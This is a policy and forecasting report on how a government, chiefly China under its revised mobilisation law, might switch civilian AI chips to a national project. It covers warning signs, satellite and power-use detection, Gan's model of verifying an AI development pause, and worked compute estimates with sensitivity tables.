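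No administration has publicly used Title I of the Defense Production Act to take AI chips away from commercial customers. In October 2023 President Biden used a different part of the Act to make developers report their largest training runs. In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in a dispute over military use of its models, but did not carry out the threat.

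Most powers under the Defense Production Act expire unless Congress renews them, so a forecaster has to check whether they are still in force. In 2026 members of Congress were considering a rewrite, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The version Davidson offered in June, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would keep Title I under the same heading.

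### Requisition in China

China's legislature revised the National Defense Mobilization Law on 28 August 2026, the first revision since 2010, and the revised law took effect on 1 October. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) quotes the law's definition of mobilisation, which comes close to defining this report's subject because it includes converting "economic and social strength into national defense capabilities".

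党建网, a website run by the Communist Party's propaganda department, published the full text of China's National Defence Mobilisation Law, in force from 1 October 2026, in *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026). Under Article 13, the legislature's standing committee decides on full or partial mobilisation when a threat arises to sovereignty, unity, territory, security or "development interests". Under Article 14, if the threat is direct and needs an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can take the necessary measures at once and report to the committee at the same time.

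Once mobilisation begins, Article 49 requires firms assigned to military production to deliver on time, and their suppliers of energy, equipment, technology, data and software to serve them first. The chapter on requisition lets governments take civilian resources when official stocks can't meet the need in time. The April draft, available in full on NPC Observer, a website that tracks China's legislature, defines these resources to include equipment, facilities and premises used for production and services. That would cover a data centre and its chips. In *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, Hoffman concludes that the state could mobilise even a commercial model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

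Article 51 of the National Defense Law already allowed the state to "expropriate or requisition" property for mobilisation, as China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) shows. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) therefore overstates what changed when it treats expropriation, in which the state keeps what it takes, as a new power. It also applies the phrase "direct threat" to the newer law in general, but in that law's text the phrase is the condition for the emergency route in Article 14.

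The institute's broader point that China might use the law short of war is sound. Kwiatkowski notes in *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia* that the term "development interests" is vague enough to cover foreign sanctions and export controls. On that reading, a tighter American ban on chips could justify taking chips from Chinese companies. The Polish think tank OSW sees no evidence that the revision is part of a plan for offensive action soon. Its *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026) describes the revision as long-term preparation for a possible conflict with the United States.

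Beijing has not publicly ordered mobilisation under its mobilisation law since the law first took effect in 2010. Local governments have requisitioned goods under other emergency laws, with mixed results. In February 2020 the city of Dali seized masks passing through on their way to Chongqing, which was also short of them, and had to apologise. The draft mobilisation law gives governments at county level and above the power of requisition, so a city could similarly obstruct a national AI effort by keeping its computing centre for its own use.

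Compensation would not remove the owners' reluctance, because the draft promises to cover direct economic losses, which would probably include lost sales but not the permanent loss of customers. Chinese companies therefore have a reason to understate their spare capacity, as American car makers did in 1940. Article 26 requires firms to give accurate data to official surveys of mobilisation potential, and the April draft included fines for firms that refuse.

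The party can also impose heavy losses without any of this. In July 2021 it banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects, and one of the country's largest education businesses collapsed within weeks. So Beijing could probably force ByteDance or Alibaba to switch. It holds back because those companies also build China's best models and pay for them with revenue from the services a switch would interrupt.

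### China's national computing network

The legal power to order the switch is of little use to an official who doesn't know where the chips are. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* quotes an article from a Beijing defence think tank arguing that resources the state can't quickly find and allocate "are just potential resources and not actual defense capabilities". China accounts for about 70 percent of the world's drone production, but researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that the industry could meet only 60 percent of the country's wartime needs.

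China is building a network that would help to find computing power, though for commercial reasons. In September 2026 the industry ministry announced that it could monitor computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). It has approved 17 regional nodes to connect facilities that different owners run. A national service platform is linking platforms in 31 provincial-level regions, and China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that its marketplace has over 10,000 business users and more than 200 suppliers. The stated aim is to give small and medium-sized firms cheap access through "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks".

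China's main economic planning agency is drafting a programme to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on AI data centres, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026). The programme would join the country's scattered facilities into one grid by 2028, mostly under the state companies China Mobile and China Telecom, with at least 80 percent of the core technology coming from Chinese suppliers.

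The engineers' timetable is slower. Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory, said in July that about 70 percent of China's computing resources were in one database that updates in real time. Over the next five years, he expects the network to start coordinating jobs within companies or between firms that agree to cooperate. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reports that moving work freely between suppliers could take one or two decades. The two timetables are compatible if the 2028 grid connects data centres without letting anyone assign work across all of them.

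The main arguments that the network would make a central switch easier concern information and ownership. An official with a live database could identify the idle sites in an afternoon, while a survey might take months. State telecom companies would give up their commercial customers more readily than private firms would, because the party appoints their managers. Common interfaces would also spare engineers from having to adapt a job to each site, which would help with tasks that can be spread across sites, such as generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

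However, a database records chips without giving anyone control of them, and a marketplace offers only chips that their owners choose to sell. The missing 30 percent may well include the most valuable chips, because companies such as ByteDance need their best clusters themselves and owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to list them. The network also connects cities but does not speed up the links between chips inside each building, so it does little for a large pretraining run.

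The network could also shrink the reserve if it succeeds. If small firms fill the municipal centres with paying work, the state will no longer be able to take those chips at almost no cost. A switch would then be easier to organise but more expensive to order. For the next few years, the easier organisation will probably matter more than the added expense, because so many of the centres are still empty.

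Unless China beats the ministry's computing target by a wide margin, Beijing would have more to gain from ordering a switch in 2030 than it does now. The ministry wants 9,800 exaflops by the end of 2030, up from 2,185 in June 2026, which implies growth of about 40 percent a year after a year of 177 percent. Doubling an AI project's compute by reassigning chips saves about eight months of growth at the recent pace, but would save two years at 40 percent.

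## Which signs would show a switch under way

A government or company that ordered a switch would probably not announce it, and the chips could stay in the same racks. Outsiders would have to infer the switch from its side effects, such as a chatbot that turns users away or an unusual order for network equipment. The earlier they recognised those effects, the more warning they would have. American intelligence analysts have worked on a similar problem since the late 1940s, when they wanted to know whether Soviet forces were preparing to attack.

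### Listing a rival's steps in advance

Cynthia Grabo described the method in *Warning Intelligence* (1987), after 30 years as a warning analyst for the Defense Department. After the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, analysts began listing the things a country would do before going to war. Some items came from common sense, since an army needs fuel and ammunition. Others came from how Soviet forces had behaved in earlier crises.

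An AI switch would involve a similar list of steps, each of which may leave a trace. It would start with the order itself and the choice of chips. The owner would then have to turn away existing users, connect the chips well enough for the new task, assign engineers and run the job.

Analysts also need a record of normal levels, because a tank division leaving its barracks means little if it does so every spring. A rival can change what looks normal. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal in 1973, and Israeli intelligence mistook the build-up before the October attack for another exercise. American analysts also misjudged it, and an official post-mortem, quoted in *Kinetic Predictive Analytic Technique* (2022), called their judgment "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong". If a company limits its chatbot every few weeks, another limit is not useful evidence of a switch.

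Analysts enter each departure from the normal level in a chronology under the date it happened, because reports often arrive weeks late and out of order. Events that seemed unrelated may turn out to have started in the same week. Grabo recommends putting military, political and unexplained events in one chronology, since specialists tend to see only the events in their own field.

Even with a good list, forecasters will miss most signs of a switch. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of troops and several missile regiments to Cuba, and Western analysts saw the ships but noticed nothing unusual inside the Soviet Union. A forecaster should therefore watch the steps that a rival can't take in private. For Chinese AI, those are mainly purchases from foreign suppliers and changes to services that millions of people use.

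### How far one sign should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is moving civilian chips to a priority project this quarter. Then a large AI service starts rationing its users. The forecaster believes that 60 percent of switches would produce this sign, and that it also appears in 10 percent of ordinary quarters. The new probability is:

(0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.030 ÷ 0.125 = 24 percent

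Even when the sign appears, the probability that a switch is under way stays well below half, because quarters without a switch are much more common. In 100 quarters, the sign would appear in three of the five with a switch and in nine or ten of the 95 without one.

A second, independent sign of equal strength would raise the probability of a switch from 24 percent to 65 percent. A sign's strength is the ratio of how often it appears in switches to how often it appears in ordinary quarters, which is six to one for each of these two. A sign that appears in 90 percent of switches but also in 60 percent of ordinary quarters raises the probability only from 5 percent to 7 percent, however dramatic it looks.

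The absence of a sign is evidence against a switch. If the forecaster looks properly for rationing and finds none, the probability of a switch falls from 5 percent to 2.3 percent. With seven independent signs of this strength, at least one would appear in about half of all ordinary quarters. Finding one sign but not the other six should lower the forecast from 5 percent to about 0.25 percent. This assumes the forecaster looked equally hard for all seven, and each absence is weaker evidence if the rival hides its work.

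A forecaster can estimate the 10 percent frequency by counting past quarters, which is why it helps to record normal levels. The 60 percent frequency is a guess, because no government has publicly ordered a switch of this kind.

Signs are seldom independent, often because one innocent event causes several of them. A popular new model can fill a company's servers, which leads the company to ration users and pushes up the price of renting chips elsewhere. Suppose rental prices rise in half of the ordinary quarters with rationing and in 80 percent of the switches with rationing. Once rationing has been observed, a rise in rental prices is only 1.6 times as likely in a switch, so it raises the probability of a switch from 24 percent to 34 percent, not to the 65 percent that would result from treating the signs as independent.

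Reports that seem independent can also repeat information from a single source, which Grabo calls false confirmation. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis's similar estimates of Huawei's 2025 output are a mild case, because they share some inputs. Before multiplying likelihood ratios, a forecaster should ask where each report began and whether one ordinary event would explain them all.

### Breakout time and where the comparison fails

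Nuclear specialists have the best-developed approach to warning time. They estimate a country's breakout time, or how long it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They divide the enrichment work still to do by the rate at which the country's centrifuges can do it. Making enough for one bomb from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 units of enrichment work, so a plant that does 5,000 units a year needs a year, and one that does 20,000 needs three months. A stock of partly enriched uranium shortens the time because some of the work is already done.

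Iran's 2015 agreement with six world powers used this measure. It limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium stock so that breakout would take at least a year, up from two or three months by American estimates. If inspectors noticed a breakout after one month, other governments would have at least eleven months left to respond.

Noticing a switch in AI is only part of what a government would have to do. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, the treaty limiting American and Soviet nuclear weapons. The assessment separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. The same three tasks would apply to AI, and each takes time.

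The comparison with uranium enrichment is imperfect in several ways. A bomb needs a roughly fixed amount of uranium, but nobody has agreed how much compute would give a rival a decisive advantage, and better methods keep reducing the compute a given ability requires. Enrichment also leaves physical evidence. Inspectors who find uranium enriched to 90 percent at a plant licensed to make reactor fuel know something is wrong, whereas a chip that trains a model looks just like a chip that serves one. Nuclear inspectors also have a legal right to visit declared plants, but nobody has a similar right to inspect a foreign company's AI chips.

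AI also has no single moment when breakout is complete, so a forecaster has to pick one, such as the end of a training run. If a rival spends a month connecting chips, two months on a training run like the one for DeepSeek-V3, and a month on later training and testing, it has a useful model after four months. Outsiders who notice after three months have one month of warning. If the rival only wants to run more copies of a model it already has, the switched chips are useful the same day and there is no warning time.

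### Seven signs of an AI switch

The lead times in this table run from when outsiders could first see the sign to when the rival gets useful output. They are rough inferences from production and training times.

| Sign | Likely lead time | Source | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies ration or withdraw public AI services | Weeks to a few months for training, none for inference | Users, company notices, response times | A popular new product, or too few chips |
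| Cloud rental prices rise | Weeks to a few months | Price lists, brokers | Growing demand, or tighter export controls |
| Phone-chip output falls while wafer starts hold | One to three months | Phone shipments, teardowns, factory suppliers | Weak phone sales, or falling yields |
| Memory makers order HBM tools | A year or more | Toolmakers' accounts, customs records | Commercial demand for memory |
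| Data-centre owners buy networking gear | One to six months | Tenders, suppliers' accounts | Routine upgrades |
| Power draw rises or becomes steadier | Days to a few months | Grid records, heat in satellite images | New customers |
| Employers limit staff travel or publication | Months to years | Conference programmes, journals, staff | Protection of trade secrets |

Signs from factories give more notice than signs from data centres because factories take a long time to convert. Phone chips are an exception. A wafer takes about five months to become a finished AI chip, and a cut in phone processor production might take three or four months to reduce the supply of phones, or longer if phone makers hold stocks. By then the first extra AI chips would be nearly ready.

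Orders for HBM tools are the earliest sign of a switch, but a company that has stockpiled tools, as CXMT has, might convert more memory lines without placing new orders.

Purchases of networking gear are probably the best evidence that chips are moving to training, because owners who only serve users should rarely buy very fast links between distant racks or buildings. Serving large models also takes fast links within a rack, so the forecaster has to know which kind the owner bought. Huawei makes its own networking gear, so outsiders would probably miss this sign there because they would not see internal transfers.

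Prices and rationing are easy to observe but have many ordinary causes. They also reflect only the chips that serve the public. A company could take chips from its video recommendations without rationing anything, and users might see slightly worse suggestions for a while. A state that took over idle municipal data centres would displace hardly any users.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, took this as a sign of a secret weapons project, and wrote to Stalin urging work on a bomb. Restrictions on AI staff are harder to interpret. In March 2025 press reports said that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports, but the company continued to publish, including a paper in *Nature* that September. A commercial wish to keep staff and protect secrets would explain the restriction as well as a national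 project would.

Somebody also has to collect these signs in one place. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the United States and its allies have no reliable system for tracking China's AI progress. An earlier CSET report, *China's Advanced AI Research*, proposed a "watchboard" with lists of indicators and keywords. A list helps only if officials act on it. In Grabo's account, a warning is useless if it stays in an analyst's mind, and the official who receives it has to trust it enough to act.

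### What satellites can and can't show

A new AI data centre is hard to hide because of its heat. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in other data centres, so the building needs very large chillers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how researchers estimate a site's capacity by comparing satellite images of this equipment with building permits and hardware specifications.

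Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out how small a site can be before this approach fails. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. It fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container. One image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every site below that.

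These methods reveal little about a change in how an existing building is used. If an owner moves chips from ranking videos to training a model, the walls and chillers stay the same. Outsiders knew that Anthropic had taken over the capacity of Colossus 1 because Anthropic announced it, and satellite images would have shown nothing important.

Some conversions change the building, as they did at Core Scientific's bitcoin mines. An ordinary data centre with 10-kilowatt racks needs much more cooling before it can hold 100-kilowatt ones. Turning on idle chips adds heat, so analysts with thermal images might notice a half-empty municipal centre becoming busier. A switch is hardest to detect by satellite at a site that was already busy with AI chips, and the large technology companies own most of those sites.

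Electricity records could in principle help reveal a switch, because people use online services less at night, while a training run draws steady power around the clock. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and that analysts need a utility's cooperation to get the records. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to classify computing work by its power use when a government is trying to hide that work. For example, an operator could run pointless calculations at night to keep power use steady.

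Coverage is also uneven. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had located sites holding about 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. Its directory covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment, and the United States has more of these sites than any other country. Someone watching China therefore has fewer baseline records to compare with.

### Gan's model of a shrinking response time

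Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, argues that the time left to respond to a secret advance shrinks as chips accumulate. In Gan's model, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop developing stronger AI models. Both continue to serve customers and install new chips, and then one secretly resumes development.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. The follower also learns from the leader, closing about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. This learning provides 81 percent of the follower's progress at first but fades as the gap closes, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

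The capability gap stays the same during the pause, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips. The follower would catch up in 12 months if it started at once, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two years.

The leader therefore needs to detect cheating faster as the pause goes on, and monitoring costs money. Gan gives each outcome a value to each country. A joint pause is worth 2.5, an open race 1.0 and a secret advance that succeeds 3.2. A country that the other catches in time ends up in the open race. If p is the chance of getting caught, cheating does not pay when:

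3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5, so p has to be at least 32 percent

In the model, evidence of cheating turns up at random, on average m times a month. The chance of at least one finding within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 percent when m × w is 0.383. Each country gains 1.5 from the pause, and monitoring reduces that gain by 27 times m, so neither will accept monitoring that yields more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056, findings a month. At that rate, deterring a secret advance requires a window of at least 0.383 ÷ (1.5 ÷ 27), or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the monitoring needed for deterrence would outweigh either country's gain from the pause.

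| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The response takes two months to begin | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The time to answer cheating by the leader also shrinks | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cannot start |
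| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

The 18.9-month figure comes from a worked example and would make a poor forecast. Gan chose the outcome values for illustration. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret advance still succeeds 68 percent of the time, which a cautious government would not accept. The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, but in the same example, a leader that ignored the cheating and restarted on schedule after 36 months would still reach the most advanced level first.

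The mechanism is more convincing than the date, and it applies directly to civilian chips. New chips that serve customers during a pause are convertible capacity, and they shorten the response time. Gan assumes the follower resumes only its usual research programme. By the same equations, a follower that also quadrupled its research compute by taking chips from its customers would gain as much as from a year of ordinary growth. It would catch up in 8.6 months from the first day, and the pause could last only until month 6.9.

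### What verification would let outsiders see

Researchers have proposed agreements under which governments would let outsiders inspect computing facilities directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one four-hundredth of Grok 3's run, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips.

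The limit of 16 is strict. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and nearly five years to reach the banned level. A rival trying to evade the agreement with unmonitored chips would have to link a great many small groups of them.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared this draft with seven other proposals and counted how many include each measure. These counts don't establish whether a measure would expose a switch inside an existing building.

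| Measure | Proposals, out of eight | Would outsiders learn of a change of use? |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip locations | 7 | Only if chips move |
| On-site inspectors | 7 | Yes, if they can check the work |
| Satellite surveillance | 6 | Rarely |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5 | Yes, if someone speaks |
| Rerunning declared work | 3 | Yes, for the work they sample |

Servers in known places could help verify a chip's location by sending it signals and timing the replies, which would show roughly how far away it was. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the replies. They still prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres, because few factories make the chips and the computing for one model can now be spread across many sites.

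To check how an owner uses its chips, inspectors could ask for a record of every job, rerun a sample in a data centre that both sides trust, and add up the hours that remain unexplained. The records would have to be very complete. A site with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If 5 percent are unexplained, that is 4.4 million, more than the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported using to train V3.

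Most of these technical methods need years of development. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often take their place, and that interviews and whistleblower programmes could verify many kinds of claim. Inspectors would see things that companies and governments want to protect, such as customers' data and the designs of new models, so a government would let them in only if it badly wanted an agreement. Even then, they could inspect only the sites they knew about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

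## How to put conversion into a forecast

A forecaster who can't see inside a rival's data centres can still estimate what a switch would add. The calculation starts with committed compute and adds something for each civilian pool:

C(t) = min(L, C₀ + Σ Pᵢ × rᵢ × eᵢ × fᵢ(t))

Here C₀ is the compute already committed to the task, and Pᵢ is the size of a civilian pool, such as the chips a country imported legally. Its owners can release a share rᵢ of the pool, and eᵢ is the conversion efficiency. Engineers have switched a fraction fᵢ(t) of the released chips to the task by date t. L is the most compute the rival can use on the task given its scarcest input.

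The formula excludes p, the probability that anyone orders the switch, because new evidence or a new law can change p in a day, while the number of chips changes over months.

### A worked example for China

ChinaTalk estimated that China needs 128,000 H100-equivalents for training, which serves here as committed compute. The pools are ChinaTalk's counts of chips by origin, rounded to 460,000 legally imported, 450,000 smuggled and 900,000 Chinese-made.

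The count covers every chip in the country, so the pools already include the training chips. The table subtracts them from each pool in proportion to its size, then counts half of the rest, on the assumption that owners release that many. The efficiencies are illustrative guesses. Smuggled chips have the highest efficiency because they are mostly powerful Nvidia chips. Chinese-made chips have the lowest because their software is weaker and outsiders haven't confirmed their stated performance.

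| Pool | H100-equivalents | Without training chips | Released | Efficiency | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 427,000 | 214,000 | 0.6 | 128,000 |
| Smuggled | 450,000 | 418,000 | 209,000 | 0.8 | 167,000 |
| Chinese-made | 900,000 | 836,000 | 418,000 | 0.4 | 167,000 |
| Total (rounded) | 1,810,000 | 1,682,000 | 841,000 | | 463,000 |

Adding the committed chips brings the total to about 590,000 H100-equivalents, 4.6 times the committed figure. Leaving the training chips in the pools would have counted them twice and given 626,000. ChinaTalk thinks training clusters use China's best chips, including smuggled ones. Taking all 128,000 from the smuggled pool gives 575,000, so the total depends little on which pool they come from.

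Owners may be able to release half of the pools without closing any service. The same analysis estimates that China's inference needs 431,000 installed H100-equivalents, and 841,000 would remain after the release. On those figures, owners could release 74 percent of the pools before they had to turn users away. But some of the apparent surplus is in transit or being installed, and ChinaTalk didn't deduct chips that have burnt out.

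The switch would also take time. Suppose engineers need two months to move the smuggled chips, three for the legal imports and six for the Chinese-made ones, working at a steady pace. The total is then about 280,000 after one month, 510,000 after three and 590,000 after six.

Stocks have grown since the count. China's official total rose by 63 percent between the end of 2025 and September 2026. If every pool and the committed chips grew at that rate, the result would be about 960,000 and the multiple would still be 4.6.

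### Why rented chips stay out

The example omits about a million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad, because suppliers could cut them off. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau took a large step in that direction in November 2026, when it announced a rule to stop customers from getting round chip restrictions by renting compute in third countries (BIS 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China.

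Some committed compute may also be abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI laboratory, usually leaves six months between major releases and expects 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute. That would put about half of its compute overseas if its pace is proportional to compute, or three quarters if its pace grows with the square root of compute. Either way, a forecast that treats all 128,000 training chips as safely inside China is probably too generous.

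### One switch, several totals

The 590,000 total covers a mixture of AI work, and both the limit and the efficiencies change with the task. The size of the best site limits a single pretraining run. Two linked sites the size of Huawei's at Horinger would cap the run at about 160,000 H100-equivalents, however many chips are released elsewhere.

Generating the attempts that a model learns from in reinforcement learning isn't limited by the capacity of any single site, and for this task the H20s in the legal pool are worth nearly seven times their H100-equivalent score. H20s make up about half of that pool, so its average efficiency rises from 0.6 to about 2.3 and the total from 590,000 to roughly 950,000. A forecaster should therefore name the task before giving a number.

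### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The 90 percent ranges for the three stocks come from ChinaTalk, and the other ranges are illustrative.

| Assumption | Range tried | Total after the switch | Multiple of committed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share released | 25% to 75% | 360,000 to 820,000 | 2.8 to 6.4 |
| All efficiencies | Halved to a quarter higher | 360,000 to 710,000 | 2.8 to 5.5 |
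| Smuggled stock | 194,000 to 1,345,000 | 490,000 to 940,000 | 3.8 to 7.4 |
| Chinese-made stock | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 520,000 to 630,000 | 4.1 to 4.9 |
| Legal stock | 395,000 to 570,000 | 570,000 to 620,000 | 4.5 to 4.9 |
| Committed compute | 64,000 to 256,000 | 540,000 to 680,000 | 8.5 to 2.7 |
| Rented chips | Half released at 0.8 | 1,000,000 | 7.8 |

The share released and the number of smuggled chips affect the total most. Better counts of Huawei's output would help much less, since the full range for Chinese-made chips changes the total by only about 110,000.

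Smuggling estimates can change suddenly. News of a plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. In the worked example, this increase adds only about 28,000 to the total after a switch. A forecaster would need evidence of several more schemes on that scale to reach the top of the range.

Doubling committed compute raises the total by about 90,000 H100-equivalents but cuts the multiple from 4.6 to 2.7. The committed figure of 128,000 depends on a guess that training clusters run training for about four months a year. If they do so for eight months, China needs only 64,000 chips for the same work and the multiple is 8.5. The claim that China could multiply its training compute almost fivefold is therefore much less certain than the claim that it could put about 590,000 H100-equivalents to work, although both come from the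 same calculation.

### Two scenarios and a probability

Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a switch in the next year. Averaging the two outcomes gives:

0.9 × 128,000 + 0.1 × 590,000 ≈ 174,000

In this example, China has either 128,000 or, after a switch, 590,000. A planner who prepares for the average, 174,000, overprepares nine times in ten and, if the switch happens, has prepared for less than a third of what China has.

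The usual 90 percent range, from the 5th percentile to the 95th, doesn't solve the problem. The top of the range is near 128,000 with a 4 percent chance of a switch and 590,000 with a 6 percent chance, so two analysts who almost agree could publish very different ranges.

Two scenarios and a probability avoid this:

| | No switch | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Probability over the next year | 90% | 10% |
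| Compute for frontier AI | 128,000 | 590,000, six months after the order |
| Plausible range | 64,000 to 256,000 | 360,000 to 940,000 |

The table gives a one in ten chance that China could devote 300,000 H100-equivalents to a single project, but a reader who saw only the average of 174,000 might conclude that it couldn't. When a new sign appears, the forecaster updates the probability and keeps the compute figures the same.

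A third column for a partial switch may be useful. If owners released only a tenth of each pool, the total would be about 220,000. One company reassigning some of its chips is probably more likely than a national order, and it would leave fewer signs.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most readers of a forecast want to know what the rival's models will be able to do, which depends only partly on compute. Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from about a month to more than a year. Analysts use "gap" to mean either of two lags. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader first had a model as good as the rival's current best. The forward-looking lag is how long the rival will take to match the leader's current best.

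In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest public American models in a test of front-end coding. Axios (2026) reacted with the headline *China just erased America's AI lead*. But the size of the lag depends on the test. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) put K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to agents and short coding problems. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which adjusts for benchmark difficulty, the backward-looking lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months.

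scaling01 expected Moonshot and its rival Z.AI to need eight to nine months to match Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced in April. American laboratories may have had stronger unreleased models, in which case the true lag was longer.

A developer's choice of tests can also make the lag look shorter. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI models, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. In DeepSeek's own results, the model matched American models about two months old. CAISI found a lag of about eight months, using benchmarks it had committed to beforehand, some of which were not public. It estimates one ability score for each model from the tasks the model solves, and every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times the odds.

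Other estimates mostly fall between these two. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. After K3 came out, thezvi guessed six months in *On Kimi K3*. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the British government's AI testers had earlier put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. K3 did worse in cyberattack tests, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the most recent frontier models. Four to eight months is a fair summary of the lag in mid-2026, with near-parity only on some coding tests.

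Converting a score gap into months also requires an assumption about how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI measured the frontier rising by 14 index points a year since the first reasoning models, so an 8-point gap should equal about seven months. But Epoch AI also found that an 8-point gap between open and closed models in early 2026 corresponded to about four months, presumably because the frontier had sped up and was gaining the same number of points in less time.

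### What extra compute would buy

A rival can immediately use extra compute to run more copies of an existing model. With 4.6 times the compute, it can run about 4.6 times as many copies, as long as the converted chips have enough memory. This estimate is enough for questions such as how many AI agents a military could put to work.

Gains in model quality are harder to predict. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, 4.6 times the compute makes a country's own research about 2.1 times as fast, but it doesn't make a follower learn faster from the leader. Assuming that the follower would take 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, Gan shows that the share of the follower's progress that comes from learning from the leader depends heavily on the size of the lead. The last column applies the worked example's 4.6 to those shares.

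| Leader's head start | Follower's progress that comes from the leader | Faster progress after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 7% |
| 6 months | 80% | 23% |
| 8 months | 58% | 48% |

At a 23 percent faster pace, a follower gains less than three months on the leader in a year, because learning helps it less as the gap closes. The 12-month catch-up time is a judgement taken from a scenario, so these figures show how the result depends on the assumptions and don't measure China's progress.

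On the much more optimistic assumption that all the progress of leading AI projects came from their fourfold yearly growth in compute, a 4.6-fold increase would equal about 13 months of progress, enough to erase China's lag. This is an upper limit, since better methods have also contributed a good deal.

Comparisons between models suggest that the limit is far too high. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November. Grok 4 took over 100 times the compute and scored 147.4 on the index against 145.1, a difference of two months of progress at the usual pace. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and Moonshot had four extra months to learn from other laboratories. Even so, compute alone seems very unlikely to produce a year of progress.

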